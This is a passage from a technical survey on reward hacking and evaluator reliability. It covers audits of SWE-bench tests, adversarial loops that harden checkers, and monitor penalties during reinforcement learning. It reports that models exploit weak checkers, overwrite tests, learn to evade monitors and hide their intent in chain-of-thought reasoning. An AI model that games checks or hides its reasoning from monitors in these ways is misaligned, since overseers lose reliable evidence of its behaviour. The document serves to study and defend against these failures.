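A checker's faults are in code that people can read and correct, so repairing a checker looks simpler than retraining a reward model. The usual repair is to make the checker stricter, which stops some bad work from passing but can also cause the checker to reject good work.

Let a be the probability that a checker passes a bad solution (a false acceptance) and r the probability that it fails a good one (a false rejection). If a system really solves a fraction p of its tasks, and each solution counts as 1 or 0, the proxy gap is

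E[R̂] − E[R] = (1 − p)·a − p·r

The two errors push the pass rate in opposite directions, so they can cancel. Suppose the system solves 60% of its tasks, with a = 15% and r = 10%. The checker correctly passes 54% of all tasks and wrongly passes another 6%, for a pass rate of 60%. This matches the true solve rate, but one pass in ten is for bad work, and an optimiser will earn reward for producing more of it. False rejections can also encourage hacking. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with swapped test outputs, models broke correct programs to satisfy wrong tests.

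A team that repairs a checker has to run it on known good solutions as well as known bad ones. If the team counted only successful hacks, a checker that rejected every solution would appear to have no faults. The good solutions should differ from one another, because a checker can accept the reference solution and reject every other correct approach.

### Stricter tests for SWE-bench

SWE-bench is a widely used coding benchmark built from resolved issues in open-source Python projects. A model receives an issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The patch must pass tests that the model has not seen, including those that accompanied the original fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates.

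Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stricter tests and ran them on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, all of which had passed the Verified tests. To find gaps in the tests, they had a language model write variants of each reference patch, and three models voted on whether each variant was equivalent to the original. A wrong variant that passed pointed to a missing test, and an equivalent one that failed pointed to a test that was too strict. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

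The method checked for both errors, but it still made some tests too strict. When Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they found 53 in which the new tests required details of the reference patch. They corrected those tests before calculating the results above.

The number of false acceptances a team finds depends on how thoroughly it searches. The earlier *UTBoost* (2025) found that 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. Of the 11,041 newer patches that Yu and colleagues collected, the UTBoost tests rejected only 105 (about 1%).

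People can also disagree about what counts as an error. In one Django task, 25 patches failed a new test because, unlike the reference patch, they did not convert a password to text before passing it on. Yu and colleagues count those patches as wrong. But their summary of the issue mentions only a change in how the program passes the password, so others might say the new test checks for something the issue never requested.

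### OpenAI's audits

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details. One set imported a function by a name that was not in the description, so a correct patch that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description did not specify, and 5.1% had other faults.

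The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI chose for their high failure rate. Even if the other 362 had no faults, the 82 faulty problems would be 16.4% of the benchmark. The choice of sample also affects which errors an audit can find. OpenAI's sample tends to exclude problems with overly lenient tests, because models pass them. Yu and colleagues started from patches that had passed, so their headline figure covers only false acceptances.

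Tests that require details missing from the problem description favour models that have already seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's later release notes. A model can therefore score higher because it has seen the benchmark, without becoming better at programming.

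OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which it later audited too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review of the flagged tasks by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). A separate review by software engineers, five per task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Only the flagged tasks received the closer review, so the estimate misses any faults that the filter overlooked.

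The Pro audit found tests that wrongly pass work as well as tests that wrongly fail it. The engineers chose inadequate test coverage, which lets incomplete work pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent review put the figure at 4.1%. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June.

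### Error handling is part of the evaluator

Some scoring errors come from code that people don't usually think of as a test, such as the program that reads a judge's ratings. Wahi describes an early prototype in which an optimiser rewrote a judge's prompt to bring its ratings of code, on a scale from 1 to 5, closer to human ratings. One revision replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote ordinary prose without the rating fields that the scoring program expected. The program could not read these answers and silently recorded a 3 for every rating. The mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt.

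A constant score can have a lower mean absolute error than a useful judge. Suppose people rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the programs correctly but scores each one point too high, so its error is 1. Rating every program 3 gives an error of only 0.5, even though it doesn't show which programs are better. In Wahi's prototype, the original judge gave many 4s and 5s, and a constant 3 was closer to the typical human rating.

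Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the mistake, although the paper's tally of automatic rejections also lists the incident. Another case involved the opposite error. A revised prompt asked an agent for a list of findings where the scoring program expected a single object, so the program crashed even though the agent's classifications were correct. Depending on how a system handles such a crash, it either stops the whole run or gives the revision a score of zero and discards it.

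How a scoring program handles a crash, a timeout or an unreadable answer is part of the evaluator, and a team should test it like any other part. Wahi's later system checks that a revised prompt still parses and keeps the same declared output format. A judge can still return an unreadable answer when that format is intact, so it is safer to count unreadable answers separately and distrust any improvement that coincides with a rise in that count.

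### The verifier-hardening loop

Manual audits are slow, and a checker can have several weaknesses at once. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), Zhong, Segal and colleagues automated both finding and repairing these weaknesses. In October 2026, many of the same researchers published an expanded version, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues). They call a checker a "verifier".

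Both papers include an audit in which three leading models tried to pass tasks without doing them. The first reports that 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) were open to such attacks, and the second reports 409 of 1,860 (22%). Both count the same 3,632 successful attacks, so the difference probably comes from how they counted tasks. The percentages are therefore best treated as rough.

The October version works as follows:

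1. **Preparation.** The system moves grading to a separate workspace, which receives only specified output files from the agent. It also gathers known good solutions, and confirms that they pass and that they really do the task.
2. **Attack.** A model reads the checker's code and tries to earn full marks without doing the task. It has three attempts per round. A judge confirms that a successful attempt was a hack and not a legitimate solution.
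3. **Repair.** Another model studies the attack and edits the checker, the agent's workspace or the list of files that reach the grader. It can consult examples of good solutions.
4. **Review.** A reviewing model blocks the repair if it weakens an important test or changes what the task requires.
5. **Replay.** The system reruns all the stored good solutions, and every one must pass.
6. **Fresh solution.** A model that has seen neither the checker nor the reference solution attempts the task honestly, and it must pass too. The system then adds its solution to the store.

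If a repair fails at any of the last three steps, the repairing model receives the reasons and tries again. If it succeeds, the next attack targets the repaired checker. The loop runs for up to 15 rounds and can stop earlier if the attacker finds no more exploits. The researchers instructed the attacker to seek full marks but did not train it.

A fresh solution can catch errors that replaying stored solutions misses. On a task to build an image classifier, one repair passed all 11 stored solutions but shortened the list of files that reach the grader. The fresh solution was legitimate but needed a file no longer on the list, so it failed. The repairing model restored the file and kept its new tests. In the June version, Zhong and colleagues had checked repairs to one benchmark against the reference solution alone, and one repair blocked a legitimate compilation method that the reference did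 not use.

### What the loop achieved

Zeng and colleagues wanted to know whether weaker models could prepare a checker for stronger attackers. For Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-Luna attacked and repaired the checkers. Three stronger models then attacked the results, with three attempts at each of 102 tasks. The table gives success rates per attempt before and after the whole process:

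| Model | Attack without the checker's code | Attack with the code | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

Much of the reduction in the first column comes from separating the grader from the agent, which cut Opus 5's attack success rate from 69.9% to 30.1% before any repair. Separation made little difference when attackers could read the code, and Opus 5 still succeeded 96.1% of the time. The repairs lowered that rate to 63.1%, with more than half of the improvement in the first two rounds.

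On SETA, a collection of automatically generated terminal tasks, Opus 5's success rate fell from 90.1% to 35.1% when it didn't have the code, and from 98.9% to 74.2% when it did. On KernelBench, where models write faster programs for graphics processors, separation with protected timing had already stopped nearly all attacks made without the code. When Opus 5 had the code, it still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts after GPT-5.6-Terra's repairs.

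Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the process to see what each contributed. These are the results with Opus 5 on Terminal Bench:

| Process | Successful attacks with the code | Successful honest attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| One repair, with validation | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One repair, without validation | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Full loop | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Loop without validation | 57.5% | 71.2% |

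"Validation" here means the review, the replay and the fresh solution. The loop without validation has the lowest attack success rate of the five, but it fails about two in seven honest attempts. With validation included in both, repeated repairs beat a single repair by 20 points, although the full loop cost about six times as much to run. The attacker's access to the code also mattered. When the attacker lacked that access during the repairs, the finished checkers let through 91.2% of Opus 5's informed attacks.

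The honest success rates count whatever the checker passed, so a small fall could mean that the repaired checker fails some good work or that it has stopped passing some bad work. Gemini's rate on SETA fell from 92.5% to 84.5%, and the figures alone do not show which happened. The 102 Terminal Bench tasks are also not a representative sample, because Luna could both solve and hack all of them.

When an optimiser makes many attempts, the share of tasks with any remaining weakness matters more than the success rate per attempt. Opus 5 broke 71.6% of the hardened Terminal Bench tasks at least once in three attempts when it had the checker's code, and 17.6% when it did not. Reinforcement learning probably falls between these two conditions, because the model does not usually read the checker but can learn what passes from thousands of scored attempts. Zeng and colleagues leave training against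 hardened checkers to future work, so their results show resistance only to a few attempts by models told to cheat.

### What a repair requires

A team needs permission to read and change the checker, a varied set of good solutions, and computing power to run the attacks. It does not need the weights of the system being optimised. Zeng and colleagues ran all their models through hosted services, at an estimated $1.45 per Terminal Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, excluding some judging and review calls. Someone who uses another organisation's benchmark can report faults, but usually has to wait for the owner to fix them.

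Good solutions may be the hardest to obtain. If nobody has solved a task, the team has nothing to replay, and a fresh solver may fail because the task is hard or the checker is wrong. People then have to compare the checker with the specification themselves, much as OpenAI's engineers did.

### Proof checkers as the limiting case

Formal proof checkers come close to eliminating false acceptances. In a system such as Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. Unlike a test suite, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers every case in the theorem. If the kernel has no bugs and the axioms are sound, a pass means that the stated theorem is true. However, the checker rejects correct arguments that haven't been written out in full formal detail.

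Even when a proof is correct, the theorem may not express what its author wanted. Suppose a company wants a sorting program and writes the requirement as "for every input list, the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof checker would correctly accept a proof of this. The author forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. Formal definitions can also differ from ordinary ones. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a theorem that uses it may mean something its author did not intend.

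If an optimiser can write both the theorem and the proof, it can earn its reward by proving an easy, useless theorem. If people set the theorem and its definitions beforehand, the optimiser can only look for a proof, and it can then hack the reward mostly by exploiting mistakes in the statement. People can test the statement as they would a test suite, by proving that a good sorting program satisfies it and that a program that always returns an empty list does not. This approach suits mathematics and some software. Nobody has a comparable formal statement of what makes an explanation of a contract defect sound, so a proof checker can't be used for that kind of work.

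## Penalising hacks that a monitor detects during training

A developer who cannot find and close every loophole in a score can still look for hacking during training. A monitor examines the model's outputs, and the developer subtracts points from the ones it flags. This discourages some hacks that the score would otherwise reward, without the developer having to fix the score first.

With the penalty, the monitor becomes part of the evaluator, and training maximises

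R̂ − λM

where M is 1 if the monitor flags the output and 0 if it does not, and λ is the size of the penalty. The new score may well be better than the old one, but the monitor's alarms are no longer an independent sign of how much hacking remains.

### Why rewarded evidence loses its independence

The argument has five steps:

1. Reinforcement learning makes outputs more probable when they earn more reward.
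2. With a penalty on alarms, an output earns more if the monitor does not flag it, even when the monitor is wrong.
3. Practical monitors miss some hacks, and they miss some kinds more often than others.
4. Training can therefore reduce the number of alarms by reducing hacking, or by increasing the share of hacks that the monitor misses.
5. A low number of alarms after training does not show which of these happened.

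Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks and never raises a false alarm. Before training, 1,000 outputs contain 400 hacks, and the monitor flags 360 of them. After training, it flags only 36 in another 1,000 outputs. There may now be 40 hacks, with the monitor still catching 90% of them, or there may still be 400, with the monitor catching only 9%. The developer needs another measure of hacking to tell which has happened.

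The third step is the easiest to dispute, because a perfect monitor has no errors to exploit and purely random errors have no pattern for the model to learn. The fourth step is possible but not certain, since a monitor can stay accurate throughout training. So penalties may still be useful, but a monitor used for training cannot certify the result by itself.

### Keeping a model's reasoning out of the reward

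Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can be unusually good evidence of hacking, because models often say in it that they plan to cheat. But models can learn to evade a monitor they are trained against. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought.

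OpenAI included a rule of this kind in guidelines for reinforcement learning that it published on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines tell developers to tune graders so that they penalise attempts to exploit the environment, but not to let automated graders see the model's step-by-step reasoning. (They also call for blocking thresholds, which concern how a developer responds to evidence.)

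*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* divides the total reward into an output reward, which depends only on the final output, and a chain-of-thought reward, which depends only on the text of the reasoning. A penalty from a monitor that reads the reasoning is part of the chain-of-thought reward. OpenAI's rule keeps this reward at zero, but the output reward can still include a penalty for hacks visible in the output.

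Monitors may still read the reasoning if their verdicts don't affect the reward. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system in which an AI reviewer examines the reasoning and tool use of OpenAI's most advanced models during reinforcement learning and passes suspicious cases to an investigating agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company also measures "monitorability" during training, or how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. These measurements give OpenAI some warning if the reasoning becomes less informative.

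It is hard to keep training pressure off the chain of thought entirely. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a reward on the answer can change both. Drori and colleagues (2026) report in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that this can make the reasoning less revealing even when the grader never sees it. Developers can also train on the chain of thought by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* concerns incidents in which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did so.

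A developer can also weaken the monitor's evidence without rewarding or penalising the model's reasoning. A team that runs training several times and keeps the model with the fewest alarms is selecting for models that evade the monitor, though far less strongly than thousands of training updates would.

### Training a small model against monitors

The most detailed open experiments on monitor penalties come from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B in the coding and medical environments mentioned earlier, and in a third where the model writes short biographies of famous people. The biography reward gives detail twice the weight of accuracy or quality, and the model learned to fill its answers with invented facts. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds, which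 changed the order of the training data. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the experiments only test monitors of outputs and activations.

Most of the comparisons use the coding environment. A program earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and the loophole lets the model overwrite the tests. Wong and colleagues tried two realistic monitors. One was an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal values. They had trained it on examples of deception unrelated to the coding task. The other was a judge, Qwen3 235B, whose prompt described reward hacking in general but did not mention the loophole. A flagged program lost 3 points.

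On test examples collected before these runs, the probe was 76% accurate and the judge 86%. Most training runs with either monitor still ended in hacking, meaning that hacks outnumbered correct programs or the model's success rate fell below half its original level.

They then built artificial monitors by randomly flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels, which gave accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%. The 90% and 70% monitors suppressed hacking and preserved what the model learned about coding at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

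### Why random errors did less harm

Two monitors that each miss 10% of hacks at the start of training would look equally accurate in a test beforehand, but their detection rates can diverge as training continues. The first monitor misses hacks at random, so every form of hack has a 90% chance of a penalty and the model gains nothing by preferring one form to another. The second misses every hack of one particular kind, which makes up 10% of the total, and catches all the others. Only the hacks it misses earn full reward, so training favours them. If the model comes to use nothing else, the second monitor's detection rate falls from 90% to zero.

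Random errors still matter, because they change how much hacking pays on average. Under the 90% monitor, a successful hack earns 3.5 points and loses 3 of them nine times in ten:

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

When hacking began to spread, the model was solving about 35% of problems honestly. An honest attempt earns 0.5 points for compiling, 3 more if it is correct, and loses 3 if the monitor flags it by mistake:

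0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

An honest attempt therefore pays 0.45 points more than a hack. (Wong and colleagues describe the second penalty as falling on correct attempts only, which would give about 1.45, but their figure of 1.25 requires false alarms on a tenth of all honest attempts.)

The same calculation works for any monitor. Let s be the share of problems that the model solves honestly, h the share of hacks that the monitor flags, and f the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake. With a 3-point penalty, honest work pays more on average when

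h − f > 1 − s

At s = 0.35, the difference between h and f has to exceed 0.65. The random 90% monitor meets this condition, with a difference of 0.80. The 70% monitor has a difference of 0.40, so hacking still gets more reward than honest work, but by a smaller margin than without a monitor. A 50% monitor flags hacks and honest work equally often, so it doesn't change the incentive to hack.

The real monitors did not pass even before training began. On the test examples, the probe flagged 51% of hacks and 9.6% of other outputs, a difference of 0.41. The judge flagged 67.3% and 3.5%, a difference of 0.64. They may therefore have failed partly because they detected too few hacks, rather than because their errors were patterned. But the random 70% monitor did at least as well as the judge despite a difference of only 0.40, which suggests that the pattern of the errors did matter. This arithmetic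 is only a rough guide, because it uses average rewards and the training algorithm rescales rewards.

A comparison between judges also suggests that a judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to the results of training against it. GLM 5.1, a more capable model than Qwen3 235B, scored almost the same on the test examples (85.2% compared with 85.7%). But the model trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of coding problems, while the model trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. Wong and colleagues say they would need to test more judges to be confident of this result.

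Training against Qwen3 235B as the judge also made the hacks harder for other judges to recognise. Across three runs, Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, which were not used in the training, fell by 34%, 33% and 30% respectively. Keeping a second judge out of the reward therefore doesn't guarantee independent evidence, because it may share the first judge's weaknesses.

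### Including easier problems

The condition above suggests that raising s would also reduce hacking. The training algorithm is again GRPO, which compares answers only within a problem, so the model's success rate on each problem matters as well as its average. Under the random 90% monitor, honest attempts earn more points than hacks only on problems that the model solves more than 20% of the time. On a problem it never solves, an honest attempt earns 0.2 points on average and a hack earns 0.8.

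Wong and colleagues compared three training sets of 992 problems, on which the model initially succeeded 20%, 38% and 49% of the time. Without a monitor, every run on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest. Hacking on the easiest set began about 70 steps later on average. Among models that hacked, those trained on the easiest set afterwards had a solve rate about four percentage points higher on the same test problems.

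To check whether easier problems had only delayed the hacking, the researchers doubled the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps and found only minor differences in hacking and performance. The problems can't be too easy, though, because if every answer to a problem is correct, all of them earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem under GRPO.

### Penalising flagged outputs or dropping them

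Instead of penalising a flagged output, a developer can drop it from the training calculation, which researchers call screening. Suppose the model gives four answers to a coding problem. One is correct, two are wrong, and the monitor flags the fourth as a hack. The table gives each answer's reward minus the group's mean, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable:

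| Answer | No monitor | Penalty of 3 points | Flagged answer dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.5 | +2.25 | +2.0 |
| Wrong (each) | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1.0 |
| Flagged hack | +1.5 | −0.75 | No direct effect |

Without a monitor, training encourages a hack as much as a correct answer. Penalising a hack that the monitor flags discourages it, while dropping the example from training neither encourages nor discourages it. If the monitor flags an honest answer by mistake, a penalty discourages good work, whereas dropping the answer only wastes an example.

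In December 2025, Wong, Engels and Nanda published a preliminary comparison of these interventions, using an earlier version of the coding environment and three runs per method. Without intervention, the trained models hacked about 79% of the test problems. With a perfect monitor, the final rate was about zero for penalising flagged answers and 0.9% for dropping them. With less accurate monitors, penalties suppressed hacking better. Hacking rose above 20% in four runs that dropped flagged answers and in one that penalised them. At equal monitor accuracy, dropping preserved about 2.3 percentage points more coding ability.

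Dropping flagged answers from training can fail suddenly when the monitor flags too many. Suppose 240 of the 256 answers in a batch are dropped, and 8 of the remaining 16 are hacks that the monitor missed. Those 8 were about 3% of the original batch but are half of what the model learns from.

A penalty can fail because it is too small. In one of the December runs with a random 90% monitor, hacking spread even though the monitor remained accurate. The average hack earned 0.8 points, more than the 0.5 that an honest but wrong program usually earned. The researchers calculated that a 4-point penalty would lower the average hack's score to −0.10, but it would also take more points from each program wrongly flagged as a hack.

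The later experiments tested stronger penalties. Hacking became less common as the monitor's share of the total reward increased, but with probes the model also learned to escape the monitor more often. The harshest version doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score. In 40% of those runs, the model ended up giving only incorrect answers. With probes, dropping flagged answers prevented one of the two forms of escape that the researchers measured, although some models still hacked. With judges, it brought no benefit.

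A probe penalty stopped hacking in all three December runs but failed in most of the later ones, probably because the probes were trained on different data. The December probe was trained on hacks from the coding task itself, while the standard probe in the later work was trained only on unrelated examples of deception. A new probe trained on examples from the coding task suppressed hacking well, although in runs with new seeds the model still showed signs of learning to escape it. A team with hundreds of examples of a hack can often close the loophole instead, so probes trained on such examples are most useful when the environment is hard to repair.

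### Asking for the hack during training

In inoculation prompting, the approach mentioned earlier, the developer instructs the model to hack during training and removes the instruction afterwards. The developer hopes the model learns to hack when asked, and not as a general habit. If the instruction already leads the model to hack, training is less likely to change how the model behaves without it.

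The December comparison included several such instructions. One told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests, and another described the loophole and how to use it. The instructions gave modest protection that varied widely between runs. After the researchers removed the instruction, some models rarely hacked, while others hacked almost all the time. Combining both instructions gave the most protection but also reduced coding performance the most.

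MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, but they studied a different harm, which is that a model that learns to hack its training tasks may go on to misbehave in other settings. Inoculation prompting and penalising hacks with an accurate monitor each reduced this wider misbehaviour in a large model. They did not examine whether the model kept hacking its original tasks once the instruction was removed, or whether its performance on them suffered. Inoculation prompting may therefore limit the wider effects of hacking without reliably preventing the hacking itself.

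Penalising or screening out hacks depends on a monitor recognising them. Inoculation prompting needs no monitor, but the developer has to describe the unwanted behaviour well enough for the instruction to cover it. Inoculation prompting also doesn't measure how much hacking took place, so the developer has to do that separately after training.

### Results beyond the coding task

Wong and colleagues used what they had learned to redesign the monitors for the medical and biography environments. They lowered the threshold for an alarm, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a stronger judge, and dropped answers flagged by probes instead of penalising them. The changes in hacking below are in percentage points, compared with training without a monitor:

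| Environment | Redesigned probe | Redesigned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | −22.4 | −23.2 |
| Biographies | −9 | −86.2 |

In medical chat, both monitors brought sycophancy down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. The probe worked this well even though it wrongly flagged 48% of the honest answers in a test set. Dropping so many good answers wastes data, but penalising them would probably have done more harm.

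The biography results show that a low hacking rate does not mean the model has recovered all the accuracy lost to the loophole. The researchers counted a biography as a hack if it was highly detailed but fewer than 20% of its claims were correct. The redesigned judge almost eliminated such biographies, yet on average only 32% of the claims in the model's biographies were correct, compared with 49% when the model trained without the loophole. The original model managed 23%, and training with the loophole and no monitor lowered that to 11%.

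The biography probe did poorly because it was trained on a general set of hallucinations. It caught 68% of the hallucinations in its own data but only about 30% of the hacks that appeared as hacking spread. According to an earlier abstract of the same paper, the redesigned monitors cut hacking from 70–100% to zero. According to the more cautious November version, some of them returned hacking to its level before training.

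These results come from one small model and three environments where the researchers already knew the loophole and could label every hack. Larger models may find more varied hacks, and a developer who doesn't know what to look for will have more trouble choosing a threshold or checking how many hacks the monitor misses.

### What these methods require

Penalties and screening require control of the training loop, because the developer has to change the reward or remove outputs before the next update. Inoculation prompting requires control of the training prompts and of what happens to the weights. A team that can access a finished model only through a hosted service can't use any of these defences on that model.

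A judge needs only the text of the outputs, and the judge itself can run on a hosted service, as Wong and colleagues' judges did. A probe needs the model's activations throughout training, because the internal values change along with the weights. It also needs labelled examples. (Steering a model's activations at run time needs similar access, but it restricts behaviour and does not score it.)

Training a model of this size takes modest compute. Each run took 8 to 12 hours on an Nvidia H200 processor, and delays in calls to the hosted judges caused much of the variation. Ten runs per method would still take a lot of compute for a large model, but outcomes varied enough between seeds that a single successful run would be weak evidence that a monitor works.

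## Limiting how far optimisation can change behaviour

Limiting how far optimisation can move the policy from its starting point requires no knowledge of specific hacks, whereas a developer can penalise a hack only after a monitor has recognised it. People usually check an evaluator on the original policy's outputs, so its scores should be most reliable for similar outputs. KL penalties, caps on the number of samples and limits on prompt edits all rely on this idea. Rules that forbid specific actions instead target hacks that someone has already thought of.

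### How much the proxy gap can grow

Let e = R̂ − R be the scoring error on an output, and suppose e always lies in an interval of width M. For example, M is 1 if an evaluator never underrates an output by more than 0.1 or overrates one by more than 0.9. Wahi uses M to limit how much optimisation can change the proxy gap.

The proof starts with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outputs. If it is 0.2, the new policy has moved 20% of its probability from some outputs to others. Moving probability from one output to another changes the error by at most M, so the average error changes by at most M times the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that this distance is at most √(KL/2). Therefore

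change in proxy gap ≤ M · √(KL/2)

where KL is the divergence from the original policy, averaged over inputs.

A developer would have to hold the divergence to 0.02 nats to keep the change below 0.1M. At 2 nats the limit reaches M, which adds no constraint because the gap can never change by more than M. The formula also doesn't measure whether the work improves.

For best-of-n, the number of samples, n, limits the divergence. Each output has a rank u between 0 and 1, which is the share of the original policy's outputs that it outscores. A random output is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n outputs has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence between these two distributions is ln n − (n−1)/n.

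*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model gives two answers equally often and the evaluator prefers one of them. The divergence stays below ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula's value keeps growing. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates.

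Combining the two bounds gives the third column of this table:

| Samples | KL at most (nats) | Limit from the KL bound | Limit from direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31M | 0.25M |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56M | 0.47M |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.96M | 0.78M |
| 64 | 3.17 | None | 0.92M |

The last column uses the largest total variation distance that best-of-n can produce, (1 − 1/n) · n^(−1/(n−1)), instead of Pinsker's inequality. This bound is somewhat tighter, but at 16 samples it still allows most of the worst possible change. Such guarantees are therefore useful only for a few samples, or for training that barely changes the policy.

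### Equal distances can have opposite effects

Wahi illustrates the problem with a model that has only five possible outputs and two different ways of scoring them:

| Output | Probability | True reward | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

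The first score greatly overrates d and e, which are rare. The second overrates a, which makes up half of all outputs and is worthless. Because there are only five outputs, the results of best-of-n can be worked out exactly:

| Samples | First score | True reward | Second score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
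| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With the first score, increasing the number of samples to eight more than doubles the true reward. At eight samples, best-of-n returns c, the best of the five outputs, 55% of the time. At 256 samples, it returns e 72% of the time and d in almost all other cases. The score rises throughout, so a team watching only the score would see no reason to stop at eight.

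With the second score, even one extra sample does harm, although going from one sample to two moves the policy a similar distance with both scores (0.14 nats for the first and 0.17 for the second). The harm depends on whether the policy moves towards outputs that the evaluator overrates.

The worst-case limit can also be much higher than the actual growth in the proxy gap. The first score's errors range from −0.1 to 0.9, so M is 1. With 16 samples, the gap grows by 0.24, compared with a limit of 0.96.

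Wahi's other example shows that one policy can move much farther from the starting policy than another and still have a smaller proxy gap. Three outputs are initially equally likely and all have a true reward of zero, but the evaluator gives the second a score of 1. One policy changes the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a divergence of 0.280 nats. Its proxy gap falls from 0.33 to 0.15 because it produces the overrated output less often. Another policy changes them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a divergence of only 0.013 nats, but its gap rises to 0.40. KL divergence therefore cannot be used to rank policies, or methods of optimisation, by how badly they hack.

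### Curves that rise and then fall

Distance can predict how a single method will progress on a given task, although it is a poor way to compare different methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their setup, which Coste and colleagues later borrowed, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and smaller reward models trained on its labels.

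With d = √KL, the gain in the gold score fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early benefit of optimisation and β describes how quickly that benefit erodes. This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

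Larger reward models and more preference data allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

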